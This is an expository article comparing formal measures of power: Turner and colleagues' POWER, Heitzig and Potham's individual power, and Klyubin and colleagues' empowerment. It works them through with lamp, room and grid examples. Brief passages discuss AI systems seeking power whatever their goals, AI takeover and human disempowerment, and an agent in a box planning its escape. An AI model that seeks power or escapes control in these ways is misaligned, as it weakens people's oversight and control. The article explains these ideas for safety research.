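# Measuring power: the ability to achieve many goals compared with information-theoretic empowerment

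## What is power, and why would anyone want to measure it?

Power usually means the ability to get things done. Money gives people power because it helps with most things they might want, such as a house or a year off work. A person tied to a chair has very little power because almost anything they might want to do is harder. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start from examples like these and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They were studying artificial agents mathematically, so they needed a definition precise enough to calculate with. Researchers working from information theory, the mathematics of communication, had already proposed empowerment, a different quantity with a similar purpose, whose definition doesn't mention goals. The word "power" covers several ideas in everyday speech, and both groups had to choose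 one.

### Power to and power over

Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring about some outcome, from "power over", control of a person, thing or process. For example, a boxer has the power to knock an opponent down, while a parent has power over a child. Brey argues that power over is a special case of power to, because having power over a child means being able to determine outcomes such as whether the child visits friends, gets sweets or watches television.

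*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2021) describes two rival camps in modern political thought. One reduces all social power to power over other people, while the other treats the power to bring about outcomes as basic and derives power over people from it. Abizadeh sides with the second camp and thinks the first confuses controlling people with getting one's way despite their resistance. A builder who puts up a fence against the neighbours' objections, for example, has overcome their resistance without controlling what they do.

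A social psychologist reached a similar view by comparing herself with Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He could hire an army and owned far more gold; she can fly in an aeroplane. If power is a property of a relationship, Pratto (2015), in *On power and empowerment*, points out, then nobody can say which of them has more of it, because the two have no relationship. She proposes to define power by the possibility of meeting one's goals, and she insists that this depends on the person and the surroundings together: a skilled stonemason cannot build a wall without stones. (Pratto's word for being able to meet one's goals is "empowerment", which is unrelated to the technical measure of that name.)

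However, Pratto judges people's power by the goals they actually have, so a prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave seems to have more power than one who still wants to get out. She partly addresses this problem by treating survival as a goal that all living things share. A more thorough fix is to also consider goals the person might have had, which is why the definition that Turner and colleagues use refers to a "range of goals".

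They take that definition from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov, under the name of the dispositional view. A disposition is a property that a thing has even if it never shows. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a miser who never spends a penny still has the power that money gives. According to Waelen's thesis on the ethics of computer vision, Peter Morriss, a defender of the view, warned against equating power with its exercise, since power "can remain forever unmanifested". He also warned against equating power with the resources that give rise to it. By that standard "money is power" is strictly false, since banknotes are no use to a castaway. A formula for power therefore has to evaluate what an agent could do with its money or computers in its current situation, not just count them.

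Waelen lists three views of power besides the dispositional one: the episodic view, about one party actually exercising power over another; the systemic view, about institutions and norms that open or close possibilities for people; and the constitutive view, on which power also shapes people's behaviour, opinions and identities. She reports that Sattarov finds all four useful. Turner and colleagues formalise only the dispositional view. This still covers some power over other people, because a general who can order troops to a border can bring about a situation in which they are there. But a measure of what an agent can achieve doesn't capture somebody else changing what the agent wants. It also doesn't account for consent. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs the players with their agreement and for their benefit,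 and whom nobody would accuse of disempowering them. A bully with the same control over the team's timetable could get the same score as the coach.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give two practical reasons from AI safety for measuring power formally. First, power helps with most goals, so a capable AI system may gather it whatever its own goal is, and recognising this requires some way to measure power. Second, people may hand control to AI systems through many small, unremarkable transfers, so somebody has to track how much power people keep. Bales explains that one measurement cannot serve both purposes, because an AI system's gain in power does not by itself show what happened to other people's power. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses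 by definition. But gaining power to do things can help or harm others. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and powerful while the patients gain abilities too, whereas an AI system might gain power by taking scarce resources that people need.

### States, actions and goals

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's situation with a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A state describes everything about the situation that the model includes. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

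A simple example is a device with two buttons, left and right, and a lamp that can be off, red, amber or green. The lamp's four conditions are the states, and pressing left or right are the actions. The lamp starts off. Pressing left turns it red permanently. Pressing right turns it amber, and the next press of either button turns it green permanently. For now, the device is reliable, so every probability in the model is 0 or 1.

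A policy is a rule for which button to press in each state. With four states and two buttons there are sixteen policies, but the buttons have different effects only while the lamp is off. So the sixteen policies produce just two possible futures: red for ever, or amber once and then green for ever.

A reward function adds a goal by assigning a number to each state of the device. Someone who likes the green lamp, tolerates red and gets nothing from the other states could have a reward function that gives 1 to green, 0.5 to red, and 0 to amber and off. Someone else might reward only amber. The device is the same for both people. Because the goal is defined separately from the device, we can ask how well one state serves many goals.

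The discount rate, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward one step later shrinks. Reward two steps later shrinks by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A rate near 1 describes a patient agent. The value of a policy from a given state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it follows that policy, and the optimal value is the highest value that any policy reaches:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots\right],\qquad s_0=s.$$

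Here $R$ is the reward function, $\pi$ is a policy, $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. For the person who prefers green, with a discount rate of 0.9, pressing left earns 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5. Pressing right earns nothing on the amber step and then 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The optimal value of the starting state is therefore 8.1, and the optimal policy presses right. With a discount rate of 0.2, left earns 0.125 and right earns 0.05, so a very impatient agent with the same preferences chooses red. The two choices are equally good at a discount rate of exactly 0.5.

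Optimal value also depends on the state. Once the lamp is red, the optimal value for this person is 5 and will never be higher, while for someone who rewards only green it is 0 from then on. Turner and colleagues use optimal value to formalize an agent's ability to achieve one goal from one state. This assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, which is a large assumption about any real agent.

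It also includes whatever the agent could obtain later by acting well now, so an agent can count as powerful before it carries out its plan. When Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, gave a short talk on power in June 2020, Rob Miles asked whether an agent shut in a box with a good plan for getting out already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this was the big issue with defining power through optimal value. The lamp example has the same problem. For the patient person, the amber state is worth 9 and the starting state 8.1, so carrying out the plan recovers only what was discounted for the delay. Turner answered Miles that an agent with consistent beliefs should not expect its own power to rise. It sees a rise when something surprises it, such as someone opening a box it had thought too hard to escape.

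### Bits and noisy buttons

Information theory begins from uncertainty instead of goals. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before one finds out, measured in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right.

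Go back to the device with its lamp off. Somebody presses a button once, and an observer who cannot see the buttons looks at the lamp, which is now red or amber. If the presser is equally likely to choose either button, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the press, and on a reliable device one look at the lamp removes all of it. The mutual information between two things is this reduction: the entropy of one minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. In symbols, with $X$ for the press and $Y$ for the lamp,

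$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

which here is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric. Seeing the lamp reduces uncertainty about the press by exactly as much as knowing the press reduces uncertainty about the lamp. That is why a piece of mathematics about sending messages can also serve as a measure of how much actions matter.

Mutual information depends on habits, however. A presser who chooses left nine times in ten leaves the observer with only 0.469 bits to learn, although the device has not changed. To describe the device by itself, information theorists take the habit that yields the most. They call anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities a channel, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing inputs can create:

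$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The reliable device has a capacity of 1 bit. Someone who only ever presses left sends no information, but the capacity is still 1 bit, so capacity is a disposition in the philosophers' sense.

If the wiring wears out so that one press in ten has the effect of the other button, the device becomes a noisy channel. When both buttons are equally likely to be pressed, an observer who sees red can be 90 per cent sure that the left button was pressed. That leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. No other mix of left and right presses gives a higher value, so 0.531 bits is the capacity. If the wiring crosses half of all presses, the lamp carries no information about the buttons and the capacity is zero. The following table shows the mutual information between press and lamp in bits. The capacity of each device is the largest number in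 its column.

| How often the presser chooses left | Reliable device | One press in ten crossed | Half of presses crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A device that crossed every press would still have the full 1 bit of capacity, because anyone who knew about the swap could work out the press from the lamp. Extra buttons add capacity only if they do something new, so a hundred buttons that all turn the lamp red have a capacity of zero. When chance plays no part, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can produce and an observer can tell apart. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, capacity in general describes what coding can achieve over many uses of a channel. It doesn't guarantee the result of any one use, and a single press of the device with a capacity of 0.531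 bits still has a one-in-ten chance of giving the wrong result.

For the patient person who prefers green, noise lowers optimal value much less than it lowers capacity. Pressing right on the worn device leads to amber with probability 0.9 and to red with probability 0.1, so the optimal value is 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 7.74. The noise has lowered the optimal value by less than 5 per cent and the capacity by almost half. With half of all presses crossed, the optimal value is still 6.3 and the capacity is zero. This person does fairly well with a device they cannot influence, because both possible lamps are acceptable to them.

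Both measures are attempts to quantify how much an agent can do from a given state. Turner and colleagues define the first, POWER, by averaging a normalised optimal value over many reward functions, to capture what the agent could achieve from that state across the goals it might have. The second, empowerment, is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what happens next. It measures how much of a difference those actions can make, without using a reward function.

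## How can power be defined as the average ability to achieve goals?

POWER starts from a list of the futures that an agent can choose between. To make the list, Turner and colleagues work out how much time each policy would spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. They call the result the policy's visit distribution:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\mathbf e_{s_t}\right].$$

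Here $\mathbf e_{s_t}$ is a row with a 1 in the place for the state at step $t$ and zeros elsewhere, so the sum has one entry for every state. Suppose the device with two buttons and a lamp starts with the lamp off, and the discount rate is 0.9. If the presser goes left, the entries are 1 for off and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for red. If the presser goes right, they are 1 for off, 0.9 for amber and 8.1 for green. The entries add up to 10 in both cases, and to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in general.

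The off state has only these two visit distributions, and once the lamp is red, only one is possible. Turner and colleagues treat these distributions as the agent's options.

An option's value under a reward function is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. For the person who gives 1 to green and 0.5 to red, the two options are worth 8.1 and 4.5, as before, so the optimal value is 8.1. The entries depend on what the world allows and not on what the agent wants, so the same list of options can be used for every goal.

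Some options are never better than all the others. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms and can cross between them at any time. It could settle in the first room, settle in the second, or walk back and forth forever. It should settle in the room it likes better, and if it likes them equally, all three plans tie. No reward function makes walking back and forth the only best plan, so Turner and colleagues call that option dominated. Leaving dominated options out of the calculation doesn't change POWER.

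### The average and its two corrections

The average optimal value, $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)$, covers many goals by averaging the optimal value of state $s$ over reward functions drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$. With IID rewards, each state's reward is drawn independently, and every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This assumption is convenient, but it isn't meant to describe what real agents want. Changing the distribution can change how the states rank.

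Turner and colleagues find two faults in this average as a measure of power. First, it includes the reward for the agent's current state, which no action can change. Second, it grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, so a patient agent would look powerful just because it counts more of the future. For example, a lamp that is permanently red gives the presser no choice, yet its average optimal value is 5 at a discount rate of 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999.

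Subtracting $R(s)$, the reward of the present state, removes the first fault. The rewards that are left have the weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3,\dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes them add up to exactly 1:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

The $\gamma$ in the denominator keeps the permanently red lamp's score at 0.5 for every discount rate. With $1-\gamma$ alone, the lamp would score 0.45 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.1, although the agent can do equally little in both cases.

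POWER is therefore the best weighted average of rewards that the agent can get from the next step onwards for each goal, averaged over the goals. An agent with no influence scores the mean reward, here 0.5, rather than zero.

The two corrections lose no information, since they can be undone:

$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}[R(s)]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma).$$

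*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) uses this identity to analyse an agent that has to start acting before it knows its goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the set-up as a game in which a human tells an AI system its objective only later. The system's expected score has two parts: the reward it collects while waiting, averaged over the goals it might have, and the discounted POWER of the state it is in when it learns its goal. POWER here measures how valuable a state is to an agent that is about to learn its goal.

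### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with three states, using IID rewards. The first is a dead end, where the agent stays forever. In the second, which can serve as a home, the agent can stay or visit one other state, from which it must return immediately. In the third, which is like one of the two rooms, the agent can stay or cross to the other side, and it can stay there too.

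The dead end has a single option, whose reward is a random number between 0 and 1. This reward averages 1/2, so the dead end's POWER is 1/2.

From the third state, the agent can have either of two rewards for ever, starting with the next step, and it takes the better one. The chance that both numbers are below some level $x$ is $x^2$, so the better of two has an average of

$$\int_0^1(1-x^2)\,dx=\tfrac23.$$

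The POWER of this state is therefore 2/3 at every discount rate. More generally, if the agent can step into any of $k$ states and stay there forever, its POWER is the average value of the largest of $k$ random numbers, which is $k/(k+1)$.

The home state takes more work. Call the reward at home $x$ and the reward at the other end of the trip $y$. An agent that travels all the time collects $y, x, y, x,\dots$ from the next step on. After normalisation, the visits away have a total weight of $1/(1+\gamma)$ and the visits home a total weight of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. An agent that stays at home gets $x$ throughout. So on every odd step the agent can have the better of $x$ and $y$, and on every even step it gets $x$ whatever it does. The average is

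$$\frac{\tfrac23+\tfrac12\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

At a discount rate of 0.9 this comes to about 0.588, between the values for the dead end and the free pair of rooms. For a very impatient agent it is close to 2/3, because almost all the weight is on the next step, where the agent has the same choice as in the third state. As the agent becomes more patient, the POWER of the home state falls towards 7/12, or about 0.583, because later steps count for more and the agent can spend at most half of them in the other state.

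| State | Average optimal value at 0.9 | POWER at 0.9 | POWER as the discount rate approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Home with a round trip | 5.79 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Free choice of two resting places | 6.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The lamp device fits the same pattern. With the lamp off, the presser can have red forever, or one step of amber and then green forever. At a discount rate of 0.9, the second option is worth one tenth of amber's reward plus nine tenths of green's. The better option averages 0.659, slightly below 2/3 because a mixture of two random rewards is less likely to be very high than a single reward. Once the lamp is red, amber or green, the buttons have no effect on the future and POWER is 0.5.

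Noise also lowers POWER, as it should. If the wiring crosses one press in ten, the POWER of the off state falls to 0.627. If it crosses half of all presses, POWER falls to exactly 0.5, the score of a dead end. The person who prefers green did well even on that useless device, but other people would dislike both outcomes, and these cases cancel out in the average over goals. This is a good reason to measure power with many goals instead of one.

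### Properties of POWER

Small changes in the discount rate produce only small changes in POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that for a given state there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma')\right|\le K\,|\gamma-\gamma'|.$$

The agent has finitely many policies, and the normalised visit distribution of each one changes smoothly with the discount rate, so the value of the best policy changes continuously. POWER therefore has a definite limit as the discount rate approaches 0 or 1, where the formula is undefined. The limit at 1 defines the POWER of a fully patient agent, even in a world where that agent never settles into one state.

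POWER also has a ceiling. No agent can do better than to enjoy the best state in the world at every step, so

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\le\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{s'}R(s')\right].$$

An agent has the maximum POWER if it can jump to any state in one step and stay there. With nine states and IID rewards, its POWER would be 0.9.

For patient agents, POWER hardly depends on anything they can easily undo. Suppose that two states can each reach the other in one certain step, and that rewards lie between $b$ and $c$. Then

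$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\right|\le(c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

An agent in the worse of two neighbouring states can walk to the better one. At worst, it gets the lowest possible reward for one step, which has a weight of $1-\gamma$, and then has everything the better state offers. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is therefore at most 0.1 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. The home state and the far end of its round trip score 0.588 and 0.579 at 0.9, well within the bound. Because the bound applies to every pair of neighbours, the two ends of a corridor of ten connected rooms can differ by at most 0.09 at 0.99. The bound does not apply if a door locks behind the agent, because the agent cannot walk back.

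We can often rank states by POWER without calculating it. Turner and colleagues say that one state's options contain a copy of another's if swapping some states for others turns every non-dominated option of the second into an option of the first. The free pair of rooms contains a copy of the home state's options, since the agent can stay or go back and forth. It can also settle on the other side. With IID rewards, the state that contains the copy has at least as much POWER. It has strictly more if it also offers a further option that is best for some goal, provided that the rewards vary continuously and the discount rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. This matches the intuition that having more useful options means having more power. The ranking requires the IID assumption or something like it, because a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER.

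### Actions that seek POWER

An action seeks POWER if it leads to states where the agent has more of it. Turner and colleagues make this a comparison between two actions. At state $s$, action $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as action $a'$ if

$$\mathbb E_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right],$$

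where $T(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. At a fork between the dead end and the two rooms, going to the rooms seeks more POWER. With the lamp off, neither button seeks more than the other, because both lead to a state with a POWER of 0.5. The presser loses POWER either way. The definition compares the actions that the agent has with each other, and it does not ask whether POWER rises or falls.

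Turner and colleagues show that an action can be optimal for most goals without seeking the most POWER, even though POWER is built out of optimal values. In their example, a fully patient agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The agent can reach three lasting outcomes after going north, including the two it can reach after going north-east. But going north is a detour if the agent's best outcome is one of the two shared ones. With IID uniform rewards, going north is therefore optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and going north-east with a probability of 2/3.

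POWER is an average over goals, so a third outcome raises it in proportion to how much better that outcome is for some goals. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on which action is best for each goal, regardless of the margin. The definition of POWER therefore doesn't imply that agents tend to seek it, and whether they do has to be proved for a given kind of world.

### Counting attainable goals

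Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also measure power by the ability to achieve many goals, but they describe goals and add them up differently. They call their measure individual power. They want an AI system to look after the power of the people around it without guessing what they currently want.

In this definition, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it when the world enters any state in the set. "The lamp is green" is a goal, and so is "the lamp is red or green". There are no degrees of success and no trade-offs. The definition requires every state of the world to belong to at least one goal in the goal family, so any outcome is something a person might have wanted.

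Their building block is goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next state $s'$ depends on how the person acts when pursuing $g$. Heitzig and Potham take this behaviour from a model of real people, so it need not be optimal. If the lamp is off, the person presses competently and the discount rate is 0.9, the capability is 1 for off, 0.9 for red, 0.9 for amber and 0.81 for green.

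The calculation resembles optimal value except that it stops at the first success, so someone who reaches green gets full credit once and nothing more for staying there. An earlier version of the measure, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), got the same effect by allowing only goals that a person cannot attain twice. They describe their notion of a goal as a compromise between two older ideas from research on side effects. Reachability concerns the states an agent can still get to. Attainable utility was used by Turner in a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks.

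The 2026 paper tries to derive the measure from requirements. Heitzig and Potham require, among other things, that capability be 0 for a goal the person has no chance of reaching, 1 for a goal already attained, and less than 1 for a goal not yet attained, since goals can lose their relevance over time. They also require that it depend only on the capabilities in the possible next states, and rise when those rise. A classical theorem of decision theory then implies that capability must be some increasing function of an average over the next states. The requirements do not determine which function. Multiplying the plain average by a discount rate is the simplest choice, and Heitzig and Potham say they make it for pragmatic reasons.

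### Why the formula is a logarithm of a sum

The requirements for combining goals are more productive, because together they leave a single formula with one free parameter:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

The first requirements make it a sum. Individual power must not depend on the names of the goals, it must rise when any capability rises, and adding an unreachable goal must not change it. There is also an independence requirement. If two situations give the person the same capability for some goal, then that goal must not affect which situation counts as more powerful. By a theorem of Debreu's, measures with these properties have the form

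$$I(s)=F\left(\sum_g f\left(C_g(s)\right)\right),$$

where $F$ and $f$ are increasing functions and $f(0)=0$.

To reflect reliability, Heitzig and Potham next require that a person's power increase when some capability is shifted from a goal they are less likely to reach to one they are more likely to reach. Welfare economists usually require the opposite for income, where a transfer from a poorer person to a richer one makes things worse. Heitzig and Potham's rule means that $f$ must curve upwards, so raising a probability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases $f$ more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

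They then require that a common delay leave comparisons unchanged. If one situation gives more power than another, it must still do so after every capability in both is multiplied by the same factor. Only powers and logarithms have this property. Unreachable goals have a capability of zero, which rules out logarithms and negative powers and leaves $f(x)=x^\zeta$, up to a constant factor. Because $f$ curves upward, $\zeta$ is greater than 1.

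Finally, power must add up across unrelated activities. Suppose a person plays two games that do not affect each other, and a joint goal consists of one goal from each. If the joint capabilities are the products of the separate ones, then the sum factorises:

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{h}\left(C_g\,C_h\right)^\zeta=\left(\sum_g C_g^\zeta\right)\left(\sum_h C_h^\zeta\right).$$

So $F$ has to turn products into sums, and the increasing functions that do this are logarithms. Base 2 gives an answer in bits. Someone who can choose between two goals in one game and among four in another, and is certain to achieve whichever they choose, has eight joint goals to choose from and so has 1 + 2 = 3 bits of power.

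The product rule in this last step ignores discounting, so additivity is exact only for a person who does not discount the future. If two goals each take one step at a discount rate of 0.9, the person attains both at the same moment, so the joint capability is 0.9, but the product is 0.81. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham used the same formula without deriving it and called the choice of the outer function "somewhat arbitrary". The newer argument gives a better reason for the logarithm, even though it is approximate under discounting.

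### Bits, certainty and staying put

If a person can choose among $k$ goals and is certain to attain whichever one they choose, every term in the sum is 1 and individual power is $\log_2 k$. This is also the capacity of a reliable channel with $k$ distinguishable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham prove bounds that relate the two quantities when outcomes are uncertain. A delay reduces power by the same number of bits however many goals there are. At a discount rate of 0.9 and with $\zeta=2$, each step of waiting reduces it by 0.3 bits.

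| Sure, lasting outcomes | POWER (IID rewards) | Individual power, ignoring delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.889 | 3 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Both measures put these cases in the same order, but the spacing is very different. POWER flattens out because uniform rewards cannot exceed 1, and with eight outcomes the best one is usually good already. The spacing matters as soon as chance comes in. An action that leads to eight outcomes for sure seeks more POWER than a coin toss between one outcome and 1,024, by 0.889 to 0.75. Measured in expected bits, the coin toss wins by 5 to 3. (Heitzig and Potham don't let their AI system plan with expected bits. They use an average that penalises uncertainty.)

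The parameter $\zeta$ controls how strongly the measure favors certainty. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, one that decides between outcomes A and B and one that decides between C and D. The first person has two goals with a capability of 1 each, so the sum is 2. The second has four goals with a capability of 1/2 each, so the sum is $4\times(1/2)^\zeta$. The sums are equal when $\zeta=1$. When $\zeta=2$, the second sum is 1, so the person with the coins has 0 bits of power and the other person has 1 bit.

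POWER has no such parameter. Whether it favours certainty depends on the reward distribution, whereas individual power favours certainty for any goal family. If exactly one of the four outcomes, chosen uniformly at random, carries a reward of 1, both people score 0.5. With IID uniform rewards, the person with two certain outcomes scores 0.667 and the person with the coins 0.617. The coins score lower because each toss yields an average of two rewards, and there is less to gain from choosing between averages than between single rewards.

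Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta=2$, mainly because of a symmetry. A person with full control over $k$ final outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If all $k$ outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which for $\zeta=2$ is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the value for full control. They interpret this negative value as the person being powerless and nature all-powerful. The argument is weak because it depends on a starting state that belongs to no goal. They require every state to belong to a goal, which rules out such a starting state and keeps individual power at zero or above.

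The two measures also differ in whether they count staying somewhere. If every single state is a goal, which is one of the goal families that Heitzig and Potham suggest, and the discount rate is 0.9 and $\zeta=2$, the dead end has 0 bits. The home state with its round trip and the free pair of rooms both have $\log_2(1+0.81)$, or 0.86 bits. Being able to settle on the other side makes no difference, since one visit is enough to attain a goal. POWER differs between the home state and the free pair because it also counts reward after the agent arrives. If staying matters, the goal family has to include it explicitly, for example by letting a state record how long the person has been there.

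On the lamp device, the same goal family gives the person 1.71 bits of individual power when the lamp is off, 0.86 when it is amber and 0 when it is red. Amber gets 0.86 even though the lamp then turns green whichever button the person presses. Green counts as attainable under individual power because the person would get it, whereas POWER is 0.5 for both amber and red. A capability in this sense is the chance that a person gets what they want, whether or not they influence the outcome.

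## What does empowerment measure, and why does it leave goals out?

Empowerment measures only what an agent can influence, so it is zero while the lamp is amber, even if the person wanted a green lamp.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted an agent to be able to judge which situations are good to be in. Engineers usually write a utility function for this, a score that suits one task and one machine, so each new task needs another. Evolution shapes animals' behaviour, but populations are finite and often small, and an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Klyubin and colleagues therefore conjectured that animals also have some general-purpose score that helps them survive when nothing more specific applies.

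Empowerment is meant to capture what several specific scores have in common: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status, and the money in a person's bank account. Each of these gives its owner more options. With more sugar, the bacterium lives longer and can reach more places to reproduce. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their introduction to empowerment, add the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open now.

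This is close to the reasoning behind POWER. Klyubin and colleagues describe the situations worth seeking as those where one "could do many different things if one wanted to". But they measure how many different things one could do instead of averaging over the things one might want, as Turner and colleagues do, so they don't have to list the possible goals or decide how likely each one is.

### The case for a measure without a task

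Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because an agent can calculate it from what its actions do over the next few steps, whereas calculating the POWER of a very patient agent requires knowing about everything the agent might ever reach.

Empowerment is universal because the same formula applies to any agent that has actions and sensors, so it can compare different bodies. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle. The agent's sensor reported which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. They used an evolutionary search to look for the arrangement of points that gave the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, the best sensors tracked the agent's position. Farther away, where four steps hardly change the signal, they tracked only the direction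 of the source. The search produced both designs by selecting only for empowerment, not for tracking position or direction.

Task-independence is the boldest of the three claims. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, tested it on a standard exercise in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger at one of four stops and delivers them to another. They calculated the taxi's empowerment over three steps and gave it no reward for deliveries. Empowerment was high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around the stop where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. The taxi would have to visit both places to make a delivery. This result is less surprising given that whoever designed the exercise had deliveries in mind and included pick-up and drop-off actions that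 have an effect only at those stops.

Maximising empowerment is not a substitute for pursuing a goal. The slogan of the 2005 papers is to keep your options open, everything else being equal, and Salge and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises empowerment won't seek out a desired state where its empowerment is low. They also say that the work has not yet proved the biological conjecture. Abel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, treats empowerment as one of the basic properties of any agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, an account of a talk and the discussion after it, Hadi reports that Abel accepted that his framework leaves out goals and that he does not yet know how to express whether an agent's influence serves one.

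### The formula

A simple way to measure options is to count the available actions, as players of the board game Othello do when they prefer positions that leave them many moves. But several actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues used channel capacity because it accounts for both.

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $A_1,\dots,A_n$, and its sensors then give the reading $S_n$. Its $n$-step empowerment is

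$$\mathfrak E_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s).$$

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the sequence at random. If the sensors show the whole state of the world, $S_n$ is the state after $n$ steps. This quantity is called endpoint empowerment because it uses only the last reading. Klyubin and colleagues also allow other choices in place of $S_n$, such as the whole series of readings $S_1,\dots,S_n$, which gives trajectory empowerment.

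Endpoint empowerment and trajectory empowerment can differ a great deal. Consider an agent that can stay in its room or cross to the other of two rooms at each of $n$ steps. Its endpoint empowerment is 1 bit for any $n$, since it must end in one of the two rooms. Its trajectory empowerment is $n$ bits, since it can produce $2^n$ different sequences of rooms.

Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also calculate it from the uncertainty about the outcome:

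$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A).$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the final reading before we know the actions, and $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Without noise, the actions determine the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence that leads to each outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. For $k$ distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is therefore $\log_2 k$.

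For example, an agent on an unlimited grid can step in four directions or stay put. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells. Over two steps it has 25 action sequences but only 13 possible end points, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits. Over five steps it has 3,125 sequences and 61 end points, which gives 5.93 bits. With the lamp off, the presser has four two-step sequences but only two possible results, red and green, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

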